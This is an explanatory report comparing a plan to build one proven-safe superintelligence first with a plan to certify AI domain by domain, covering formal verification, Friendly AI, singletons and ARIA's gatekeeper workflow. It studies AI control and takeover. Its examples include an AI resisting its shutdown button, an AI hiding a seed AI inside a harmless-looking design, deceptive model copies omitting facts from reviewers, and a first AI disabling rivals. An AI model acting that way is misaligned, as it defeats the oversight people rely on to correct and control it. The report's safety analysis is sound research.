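# Building one proven-safe AI first, or certifying AI domain by domain: two strategies for provable safety

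## What a safety proof is and the two plans for using one

Provably safe AI is AI whose safety rests at least partly on mathematical proof. No frontier model has such a proof today. Instead, developers and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour before a model is released, and the developers correct what turns up. This testing finds faults but doesn't show that none remain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a clean record supports only a narrow conclusion. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same. Other drivers, for example, may become more aggressive around such cars once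 they are used to them.

A proof covers every case within its scope, including cases nobody thought to test. Researchers who want safety proofs for AI have proposed two ways to use them. One is to build a single superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, and prove it safe before anyone else builds an unsafe one. The other is to certify less capable systems in one field after another, such as electricity grids, while laws and treaties restrict AI that has no proof.

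### A proof about a thermostat

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a system satisfies a stated property. A thermostat is about the simplest physical example. In *Safe Temperature Regulation*, Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues (2026) designed a thermostat, proved that it keeps the air between a minimum and a maximum temperature, and tested it on an incubator, an insulated box with a heater and a fan. At regular intervals, the program decides whether the heater should be on or off, and neither choice is always safe. If the heater stays on too long, it stores so much heat that the air keeps warming past the maximum after the heater switches off. If it stays off too long, the air falls below the minimum before the heater can warm it.

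The proof needs a description of how heat moves, and two equations supply it. Electricity warms the heater. The heater warms the air at a rate proportional to the difference between their temperatures, and the air loses heat to the room in the same way. Write H for the temperature of the heater, A for that of the air and S for that of the room. The air stops warming when it gains heat exactly as fast as it loses it, that is, when g(H − A) = k(A − S), where g and k measure how easily heat passes from heater to air and from air to room. At any peak, then, the air temperature is

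A = (gH + kS) / (g + k).

During one interval of t seconds, a heater with power P and heat capacity C can warm by at most Pt/C degrees. So the program may switch the heater on only if the formula, with H + Pt/C in place of H, still gives no more than the permitted maximum. A similar rule governs switching off. The incubator starts in a safe state, and any round of deciding and heating that begins in a safe state also ends in one, so by induction the incubator stays safe however long it runs. This holds for any heater, box and room that meet the listed assumptions.

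KeYmaera X, software for proofs about machines that obey physical laws, checked the argument. Someone who wants to rely on the thermostat has to trust the small core of that checker and the accuracy of the heat equations, but not the designers, who had made several assumptions without noticing. For instance, they assumed that the heater is strong enough to start warming as soon as it comes on. The argument for the lower limit fails without that assumption, which they discovered only when they tried to write the proof.

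Isasa and colleagues then ran the program on a real incubator, with a permitted band only 1.25 °C wide. They fitted the equations to measurements in two ways, and the air temperature stayed within the band with both sets of values. It also did so when they nearly doubled the value for the air's heat capacity, which isn't used in the switching rules. But when they raised k, the value for heat loss to the room, by half, the temperature left the band. The theorem was still true, but it now applied to a box that loses heat faster than the real one.

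The choice of property also limits the result. "The temperature" here is the average of two sensor readings, and the equations treat the air as if it were all at the same temperature. One corner of the box could be too hot for whatever is in it while the average stays within the band.

Cryptographers have met this problem with higher stakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe superintelligence, collected cases in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an efficient method of breaking his encryption scheme would also be an efficient method of factoring very large numbers, which mathematicians assume to be hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could do much better by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing.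 Rabin's mathematics was correct, but the formal definition of an attack had left that one out. Sometimes the mathematics is wrong too. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a new digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later another group broke the scheme, and the proof turned out to contain an error. Checking proofs by computer is a good defence against such errors, but not against an attack, or a hot corner, that the definition leaves out.

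### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues generalized this pattern to AI. They use the name "guaranteed-safe AI" for a family of approaches in which an AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee made from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the thermostat example, the world model is the heat equations with their assumptions, the safety specification is the permitted temperature band, and the verifier is KeYmaera X.

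The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI system acts. It must be detailed enough to work out the effects of anything the system does. A proof needs a world model to establish outcomes in the environment, such as that an incubator never overheats. Without one, it can only link the program's inputs to its outputs, for example by showing that the program cuts the power whenever the heater passes a certain temperature. The model need not describe the whole world, but it has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and any simplifications should err on the side of caution. People are the hardest part of most environments to model, because nobody has an equation for what a person will do next. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model include a set of things a person might do and that the proof hold for all of them.

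The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how improbable they must be. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the public would ideally settle those levels of risk by collective deliberation. A thermostat's specification takes one line, but nobody knows how to write one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler stand-in for harm may match actual harm well in ordinary use but stop matching it once a capable system is optimising against it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which rules out an instruction to maximise some quantity without limit.

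The verifier produces the guarantee. The strongest kind is a proof certificate, which is evidence that the system meets its specification relative to the world model. A weaker guarantee is a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure or, if nothing better is available, an estimate of that probability that approaches the true value as the computer runs longer. Finding a certificate may be extremely hard, but checking one is easy and takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. So even if an AI that nobody understands designed a system and wrote a proof that nobody could follow, people could rely on the result if they trusted the checker, the specification and the world model. Two governments that distrust each other could each run the check themselves.

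How much work this takes depends heavily on the field. The heat equations of an incubator fit on two lines. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification is to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and to accept those with beneficial uses. Its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and a trustworthy version would cover a large part of biology.

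Errors in a world model also build up over time, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect. If a proof covers n steps of operation, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the proof justifies a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will meet its specification throughout. A system that acts once a minute for a year takes 525,600 steps. If the chance of a modelling error is one in a million per step, the confidence is only about 59%, even if the proof is flawless. To get above 99%, the chance of an error has to fall below about one in 52 million per step.

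### Friendly AI, singletons and sovereign AI

The hope of proving an AI safe is older than this scheme and first concerned a much more powerful machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the line of research that MIRI pursued, set out the idea of Friendly AI in the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). There the term covers any AI, up to and far beyond the human level, that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and that benefits people without harming them. This report follows later usage, which narrows the term to a superintelligent AI designed from the start to have, and keep, goals that are good for humanity. Yudkowsky ruled out any design that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because such a design would fail as the AI improved itself. A Friendly AI should do the right thing whether it runs a city's traffic or becomes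 what Yudkowsky called an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system.

No engineer could write a world model for that second job in advance, so the proofs were of another kind. MIRI explained that they would probably concern the AI's internal structure and not its behaviour in the physical world. In 2005 Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could prove each rewrite of its own code correct, as engineers with computer help prove a processor's design correct. This appealed because in a consistent system of logic a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. MIRI still did not promise certainty. Its message was that Friendly AI would definitely fail without a proof, but that "if we prove it correct, it might work".

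The term "singleton" often appears alongside Friendly AI. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton. Bostrom also includes a moral code, if enough people adopted it, if they could monitor and enforce it, and if it coordinated behaviour across the whole world. A singleton could contain as many independent people with conflicting aims as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

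A sovereign AI is one that pursues broad, long-term goals in the world on its own authority. This term also comes from Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts a sovereign with an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign does not have to rule over others. In the entry on self-directed AI at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, the word means self-sovereign and does not imply anything about who governs. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that works in an office and never takes over the world, which would be a sovereign but not a singleton. A singleton also does not have to be an AI, since a world republic run entirely by humans would qualify.

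The distinction matters because a sovereign makes mistakes more serious, even if it governs nobody. According to the Alignment Forum entry, deliberately building one means trusting the AI more than its programmers whenever they disagree, and accepting that it will have no off-switch except one it chooses to keep. The entry also describes a superintelligent sovereign as the hardest possible kind of AI to get right, and probably the wrong kind to attempt first.

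### The two plans

In the build-first plan, a small team works out how to give a superintelligent AI good goals and proves that the AI will keep them while it improves itself. The team then launches this single sovereign AI before anyone builds an unsafe one. From then on, the AI uses its power to protect the world from dangerous rivals.

Under the domain-by-domain plan, companies and public bodies deploy verified AI systems in one field after another, each with its own world model, specification and guarantee. Regulation and international agreement restrain general-purpose AI that has none of these, and nobody launches a sovereign. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up a version of this plan in 2024. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* set out the original aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper", but since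 May 2026 the programme has concentrated on mathematical tools and cybersecurity.

The first plan ends in a singleton, and the second could come close to one. An international agreement strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project on Earth would have some of the powers in Bostrom's definition, though it would probably fall short because a treaty on AI would not set taxes or draw borders. Both plans need something that can stop unsafe AI everywhere, but the first relies on a machine and the second on a set of institutions. They also require very different proofs. The first plan needs a proof about an AI that rewrites itself, finished before anyone launches one, while the second needs many proofs about grids, vehicles and laboratories, some of which could come years after others.

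## The plan to build one proven-safe AI first

Yudkowsky developed the case for the build-first plan between 2001 and 2008, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. He argued that the first superintelligence would have enough power to settle what happens afterwards. Most of the people who might build it would not take enough care, and nobody could persuade or compel them all to. Nor could they make it safe by adding safeguards at the end. But one safe superintelligence could stop every unsafe one, so a small team would do more good by building one than by campaigning.

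### The power of the first superintelligence

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that people would eventually build machines intelligent enough to improve their own intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retell his argument that these machines, having improved themselves, would find further improvements and quickly far surpass human intelligence.

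The plan also needs a way for the AI to turn intelligence into physical power. In 2001, Yudkowsky suggested using commercial laboratories, which already made DNA to order and turned it into proteins. He reasoned that an AI that could work out how proteins fold could design molecular machines, order the parts, and have nanotechnology about as soon as the laboratories delivered them. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, and no such machines followed. But predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing a working machine, so this is stronger evidence against the timetable than against the idea.

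*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), made the claim more precise by describing a "first-mover effect". The first AI to cross some threshold could wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly, or prevent hostile AIs from arising or doing harm if it were Friendly. The chapter gives several examples of thresholds. One AI might go from improving itself to superintelligence within weeks, before any rival got started. Two AIs might be almost level, but the leader might solve protein folding three days earlier, get nanotechnology six hours earlier, and use it to disable the other. Or the first AI to take over the internet's computers might keep all others out. The plan therefore depends both on how quickly AI improves, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length, and on whether the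 leader can turn even a short lead into control.

In 2001 Yudkowsky gave a reason to prefer one safe AI to many. He imagined a future in which each new superintelligence runs its own territory, under whatever definition of Friendliness its builders chose. Most might be good, but as more were built, one would eventually be an aggressor and conquer every territory that lacked impregnable defences. If every territory did have such defences, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of one whose rulers tortured them.

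For these reasons he expected a Friendly AI to become the solar system's "operating system". People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but they couldn't, for example, turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. However, he wanted the AI to decide this rather than the programmers, and to choose many independent civilisations over one overseer if the facts showed that would be better.

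### Why campaigning looked worse than building

Yudkowsky considered two political alternatives in 2001 and rejected both. He thought regulation would fail because a court or inspector could confirm that an AI project includes certain features, but not that the programmers understand why those features matter. A law requiring well-organised code would have the same problem, since programmers who don't grasp the concept would write code that only looks organised. He thought a review board would help only if one of the leading projects were even less competent than the board, and that the board would impose its ideas on all the more competent projects.

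The other alternative was relinquishment, an agreement never to develop the technology. He argued that as computing got cheaper, the ability to build AI would spread from states that ignored the ban to factions, and eventually to a lone hacker. He challenged anyone who thought the world could give up computing power to first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. So far, a few companies with enormous data centres have built the most capable models, which makes a ban look easier to enforce than he expected.

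He also thought that people misjudge the odds when every option is frightening. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of extinction. To many people this sounds better than a guaranteed 20% risk, because it might avoid the danger entirely. But its overall risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. The figures were only an illustration, but they show how someone very worried about superintelligence could still want to build one.

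*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explained why time was short. People could produce a dangerous self-improving AI by combining techniques that worked for reasons they didn't understand, by letting programs evolve, or by using brute force. Faster computers made this easier but didn't help with Friendliness. Any given "meddling dabbler" would probably fail, but there were plenty of them, and computing power kept growing. If the careful team launched first, its AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky insisted that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, though critics doubt that a small team can decide even this much for everybody.

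In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky divided strategies against global risks into three kinds. A unanimous strategy needs everyone's cooperation, so a single defector can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough determination, talent and money in one place to carry out a particular task. Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but they take decades, and he warned that even one person's lifetime of work wouldn't be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but vastly easier than achieving worldwide political change.

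For AI, he argued, a majoritarian strategy makes sense if a majority of Friendly AIs can protect humanity from a few unfriendly ones, and if the first AI can't cause a catastrophe by itself. Legislation might then work even if some developers broke the law. If the first-mover effect is real, the second condition fails. His case against campaigning therefore depended on this effect as well as on pessimism about politics, and anyone who doubts the effect has much less reason to prefer a small team.

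The comparison with a hundred million dollars also omits the probability that the team solves the problem of building a Friendly AI, and solves it first. A successful political campaign would deliver the restriction it aimed at, whereas the money only pays for an attempt. Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) makes a related criticism, that the plan discounts politics before superintelligence arrives.

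### How much safety would slow the team down

In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as building the rest of it. On that estimate, a careless rival would save so little time by skipping the work that differences in funding or talent would matter more.

Yudkowsky pictured the race as a line falling toward a row of peaks. The line is the intelligence needed to build an AI, which falls as computers get faster. Each peak is an existing project, and its height is the intelligence of the team. When the line touches the highest peak, the smartest team builds the first AI, and that team could probably also understand Friendliness. With far more computing power, this protection disappears because a project can evolve an AI without designing it. Safety then takes up most of the remaining effort, so a project that skips it wins the race.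 Yudkowsky thought humanity might get through this with ten leading projects, since all ten might happen to be careful, but not with a hundred. Modern AI looks more like the case with abundant computing power, because developers use huge amounts of it to train models and don't write out the models' reasoning by hand.

Yudkowsky's own estimate of the difficulty also rose. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled realising in late 2002 that AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been catastrophic if they had worked. He concluded that he had to stop and say that he wasn't ready to write code. He didn't accept other projects being worse as an excuse, because even the best available project could kill everyone. When other researchers said that delay would let someone careless build AI first, he suspected that losing to a competitor felt more real to them than making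 a fatal mistake.

### Shane Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, replied in the comments. He understood the plan as solving Friendliness before building a powerful AI, which he thought was risky. He argued that someone who works on Friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. He also thought solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building a powerful AI, so a team that starts with Friendliness is unlikely to build one first.

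Yudkowsky answered that these weren't two separate stages. He described Friendly AI research as AI research that ruled out large parts of the space of possible designs as unstable, and said programmers couldn't add "do the right thing" as a module. He had already found basic problems that looked fatal to him, and other researchers wanted to press on without understanding even those. He advised ignoring rivals and time pressure, because a person focused on them couldn't see what the problem required.

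Legg pointed out that this made his objection stronger. Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, so it would probably not finish first. If it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Legg instead wanted to maximise the safety of whichever powerful AI came first. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence, he preferred one that would probably kill us to one that almost certainly would.

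Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, defended the plan. He said there was no point in finishing sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. He didn't demand certainty. He counted a design known to have a 1% chance of success as a Friendly AI design, though a poor one, and said the team should launch it if doom was otherwise 99.9% likely. But he thought safety was such a small target that a near miss was no better than a wide one, and he considered a precaution of unknown value only a ritual. Legg replied that a team's commitment to the theory of Friendly AI makes no difference if somebody else launches first.

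Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful team has a 5% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance that its design works. Its plan then has a 4.5% chance of success. If Legg could instead persuade the likely winner to take precautions that raise its chance of a safe outcome from 1% to 10%, the gain would be nine percentage points, twice as much. Nesov would have to answer that no precautions short of a real theory could raise the chance much. So they mainly disagreed about whether partial precautions can make AI much safer.

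Nobody has settled that question, but Legg was right about the race. MIRI never came close to building a powerful AI, and large companies, including the one Legg co-founded, now lead the field. In Nesov's view, the theorists could still matter if they persuaded the leading project to hold back its AI and let them develop a Friendly design from it. But that again requires persuading outsiders, which the build-first plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

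### The October 2013 conversation

Five years later, in October 2013, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, defended the plan to three people who took the danger seriously but doubted the strategy. The three were Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a transcript of the discussion.

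Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem and probably wouldn't, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of going to some random project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and handing over results that would make its AI safe. The builders would need to have worked with far more concern for safety from the beginning, but they didn't have to be MIRI. If America's National Security Agency had a more advanced Friendly AI project, he would admit that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on it.

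The sceptics asked Yudkowsky how much of an AI needed this care. Amodei raised the example of a vision system that Google might build by statistical learning, without considering safety. Yudkowsky was basically happy to use such a part in a Friendly AI, provided that its builders understood the learning algorithm and the part made no decisions about policy. He worried about the parts that control how the system changes itself, since a mistake there could permanently alter its purpose. He could imagine reusing pieces of someone else's AI, but not adding Friendliness to its finished architecture. He thought choosing the right goals would be about 10% of the work, and the other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that those goals survived self-improvement. In 2001 he had treated safety as a small addition to an ordinary AI project, but now he thought most of the project had to meet an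 unusual standard.

Steinhardt saw a trade-off between technical safety work and outreach. The more technical work researchers do, the later in development someone can apply it. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because developers have to agree to it early. This need for early agreement fits poorly with the plan to build one proven-safe AI first, which starts by giving up on persuading developers.

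Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was, if anything, harder than MIRI believed. He said the odds of solving it were basically zero without better tools, which would come from progress in AI itself. He had proposed an AI that, like Google Maps, works out a plan and shows it to people, who are free to ignore it. Yudkowsky replied that people would follow recommendations they didn't understand. For example, he said, a design for a facility to cure malaria might contain the seed of another AI under a harmless label. Amodei expected tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning to catch this. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because AIs were easier to understand from the inside.

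Karnofsky also considered the problem too big for any team Yudkowsky could assemble. He thought it needed to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working independently. Muehlhauser admitted it was reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky said he didn't really think in those terms, but looked at the problem and tried to direct resources to it. He said a public field would attract him more if he could picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Muehlhauser shared this concern about publishing, because others could use the research to build any kind of AI.

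Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back, often with governments taking control. Yudkowsky believed that politicians could understand asteroids and climate change, and biotechnology to some extent, but not AI. He was too pessimistic at least about getting their attention, since 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain in November 2023.

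The group discussed at length whether outsiders could do the work. Yudkowsky doubted it because people kept inventing schemes for Friendly AI without trying to break them, a routine practice in computer security. Amodei objected that all his examples came from Friendly AI, the field whose importance was in dispute. Karnofsky's simpler explanation was that few people took the subject seriously, so few had thought hard about it. He expected that to change once the subject became respectable. Many capable researchers did later take up AI safety, as he predicted, but it is not yet known whether they will solve it.

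The meeting ended on a problem that shows how far MIRI was from a finished design. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that pursues a goal and can rewrite itself, but has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed an AI that gets the best result it can while always obeying a shutdown signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI would try to stop you from pressing the button. Steinhardt agreed but thought other problems had to come first, and neither man had a solution.

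### From building an AI to calling for a halt

In the conversation, Yudkowsky imagined a team that roughly knows what its AI should ultimately do but doesn't trust itself to get it right on the first attempt. He said such a team should use its AI to get out of that situation, not to rearrange the galaxy. MIRI later made this the main plan. Its December 2017 fundraising appeal described a minimal AI with only enough power to end the acute risk period, the time during which someone could build a catastrophic AI and nothing reliably prevents it. The step that ends this period is known as a pivotal act. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. He meant it to indicate how much power the task required, not as a proposal.

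The builders of a limited AI don't have to define humanity's deepest wishes before launch. But they still have to finish before their rivals, and their AI must be able to stop every rival while doing nothing else on that scale.

MIRI started new lines of technical research in 2017 and kept most of the results private. In December 2020 it reported that this research had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it no longer expected alignment work to succeed in time. Its new objective was to convince the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI worldwide. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI published a draft treaty the same year.

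By the 2008 chapter's definitions, this strategy is majoritarian and close to unanimous, because one powerful country outside the treaty could defeat it. MIRI still wasn't optimistic about politics, but it had lost confidence that a small team could solve the technical problem in time. The comparison with a hundred million dollars had left out the probability that such a team would succeed.

Others kept the plan to build one safe AI first but dropped the requirement to prove it safe. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company promised a "straight shot" to a safe superintelligence, with no other products and no short-term commercial pressure. It said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but didn't promise a mathematical guarantee of safety. By April 2025 it had reportedly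 raised about $3 billion, thirty times the sum in Yudkowsky's example. That November, Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to place more value on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like.

Anthropic reasons similarly, though it sells its models. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. This is close to what Legg recommended in 2008, and Nesov's objection applies to it too. Without a proof or other strong evidence, a careful company that wins the race may not know whether its AI is any safer than its rivals'.

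## The plan to certify AI one domain at a time

The domain-by-domain plan grew out of a 2022 proposal that still centred on one powerful AI, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It was written by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who posts online as davidad and was later lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Like MIRI, he wanted a single AI to end the acute risk period, and wanted its safety proved before launch. But he wanted the proof to cover the AI's effects on the physical world, a large group of stakeholders to approve the AI, and its mandate to expire. Within two years he had dropped the single AI and kept most of the rest.

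### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple's design separates describing the world from planning and acting in it. DeepMind's MuZero, a program that plays Go and other games, plans with a learned model, but its developers didn't train that model to be readable. Dalrymple wanted a world model that people understand as well as they understand existing science, and accurate enough to plan an end to the acute risk period. AI systems would draft the model, and people would review each change.

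*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread in 2023, compares such a model to a mixture of Google Earth and two video games. The model would need detail down to the level of quantum chemistry, but only where that matters, such as in a room where a robot is doing a chemistry experiment. Dalrymple agreed that building it would be one of the largest scientific projects in history, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

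Nobody could be sure that any one model was right, so he proposed using a set of them. A policy, the rule by which the AI chooses its actions, would have to be safe under every model in the set. If three models gave probabilities of disaster of one in a million, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred, the policy's risk would count as one in a hundred. For the incubator, this would mean proving the switching rules safe for a range of heat-loss rates. If the range included the true rate, the rules would keep the air within its limits. But if the range were too wide, there might be no moment when the program could safely switch the heater on.

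The same difficulty arises at planetary scale. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the set must be broad enough to expose whatever a hostile AI hopes to hide from its overseers, but narrow enough that some useful policy still passes. The commenter thought that finding such a set was most of the work, and that a toy example should be able to show it can be done. Dalrymple reportedly agreed and had this on a list of things to demonstrate.

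The specification was less ambitious than Yudkowsky's goal of acting on what humanity would want if it knew more. Dalrymple looked for conditions that would rule out the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. Kolly and Segerie report that he compared this to protecting someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which takes no understanding of music. He was optimistic about finding conditions good enough for a few weeks, but Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to rely on them for decades while the AI did something as far-reaching as a pivotal act.

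Developers would train several policies, and a program would calculate how well each one served each stakeholder. It would pick a policy that nobody could improve for one stakeholder without making it worse for another. The stakeholders would then read reports on that policy and on how the world would develop without it, and decide, perhaps by a weighted vote, whether to deploy it. Kolly and Segerie asked who the stakeholders would be, since countries, religions, companies and future generations might all have a claim.

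Once deployed, the top-level policy would make the large decisions and assign tasks, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm, to narrower systems with short deadlines. It would also have a deadline itself. During training, the reward turns negative if a system hasn't shut itself down by its deadline. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt couldn't design a shutdown button in 2013; this plan uses a timer instead, and an AI trained successfully in this way would have no reason to resist the timer. Dalrymple suggested a limit of some decades for the top-level policy, while Kolly and Segerie gave a week as an example. A timer of either length can't reverse what the AI does before time runs out.

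Dalrymple argued that if any of his assumptions was false, people would discover this before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the proof, because nobody would deploy the system without one, but less convincing for the world model. The thermostat's designers found their hidden assumption because the proof failed without it, whereas a proof that relies on a model of the whole world may succeed even if the model leaves out something important.

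The plan also depended heavily on politics. Kolly and Segerie expected that the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year while the work went on. The pause would have to come when AI was already close to human level, because the modelling depended on AI assistants of about that ability. Dalrymple therefore needed both a pause and a machine that could end the acute risk period, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted the machine because he didn't expect anyone to get a pause.

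### The gatekeeper workflow

By March 2024 Dalrymple was a programme director at ARIA and considered the 2022 draft largely outdated. In *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for a new research programme, he no longer asked for a top-level policy. The programme would show that certified AI could beat existing methods in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Ending the acute risk period remained a distant aim. He hoped that certified systems would eventually help defend humanity against rogue AIs, and that rival powers, once convinced of this, would agree to use frontier AI only inside certified systems. He supported this argument with a simple game-theoretic model.

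The thesis centers on the gatekeeper, a workflow that lets an AI system operate only with a proof that it stays within agreed limits. Suppose a health service wants an AI to decide how much of each medicine to order and which hospitals to send it to. The developers copy an existing frontier model and train each copy for a different job.

Some copies help write the world model by reading papers, cleaning up data about deliveries and demand, questioning experts, and proposing changes in a formal language. Another copy helps patients, doctors and managers work out which risks they would accept for which benefits, and turns the answers into a safety specification. People review every change, much as programmers review changes to shared code.

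Another copy learns to do the ordering by trial and error, with training designed to make the result easy to verify. Yet another searches for a proof that, from any starting situation the world model allows, the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below the agreed limit. If it finds a situation in which the system fails, such as a factory closing during a flu epidemic, the developers can add that situation to the training. If it finds a proof, it produces a certificate, which is confirmed by a simple checker that people have formally verified. The system starts ordering medicine only after the certificate is confirmed and the stakeholders decide that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

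Dalrymple limited the AI copies that help with the world model and the specification to roughly human ability, but allowed the others to be far more capable. The proof checker would catch a deceptive copy that searches for proofs, but if a copy working on the world model deliberately left something out, human reviewers would be the main protection.

One of Dalrymple's sample specifications allows at most a one in 10,000 probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway. But the rule's effect depends on how "nothing" is defined. If it means that nobody orders any medicine, many patients would be harmed anyway, so the rule would excuse the AI for almost any shortage. The health service would have to define "nothing" as continuing with its present ordering system.

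The proof doesn't have to cover every decision in advance. In one arrangement Dalrymple suggested, a fast verifier checks before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. As with the thermostat, the argument is an induction, because every permitted action leaves the backup able to restore safety. Dalrymple also wanted software to compare incoming data with the world model while the system runs. In the incubator, such a monitor might detect that the box was losing heat faster than the equations predicted.

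### Three sceptical claims and the choice of a domain

Dalrymple organised the programme around three beliefs that he expected from sceptics, and gave each to a separate strand of work:

- **Tooling.** Sceptics say that nobody can formally define what it means to be safe in the real world. The tooling strand would build software with which experts who aren't mathematicians could describe a power grid or an epidemic and specify what counts as safe. The descriptions would have to fit together, because a lockdown, for instance, changes the demand for electricity.
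- **Machine learning.** Even with a definition, sceptics say, training an AI that provably meets it wouldn't be competitive. The machine-learning strand would train a controller for an important system, in simulation, that had a proven limit on its risk and still outperformed uncertified controllers, both in normal running and when things went wrong.
- **Applications.** Finally, sceptics say that nobody would use certified AI because the economy would adopt the ordinary kind. The applications strand would get an organisation to run a certified system in its real operations.

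Dalrymple wrote that a system's safety doesn't matter unless people will accept the system in place of less safe alternatives. By that standard, success in the other two strands would count for little unless the applications strand also succeeded.

Dalrymple wanted the tools to be open source, partly so that rivals could check one another's certificates. But he wanted to keep the machine-learning work secret at first, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for someone whose specification was harmful. Muehlhauser had a similar worry about publishing research on Friendly AI.

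For a first demonstration, Dalrymple looked for fields that experts already understand and can measure, and whose difficulty comes from many moving parts. Small initial differences shouldn't make the outcome unpredictable. The field should require enough trust that unreliability is what currently keeps AI out. It should also have an existing method to compare the new one with, and offer benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Ideally the same problem would come in many sizes, from trivial to too large for today's methods, so that researchers could measure their progress. He also wanted data free of systematic bias or a plan for dealing with it, and warned that a model of crime could encode bias in ways that are hard to notice.

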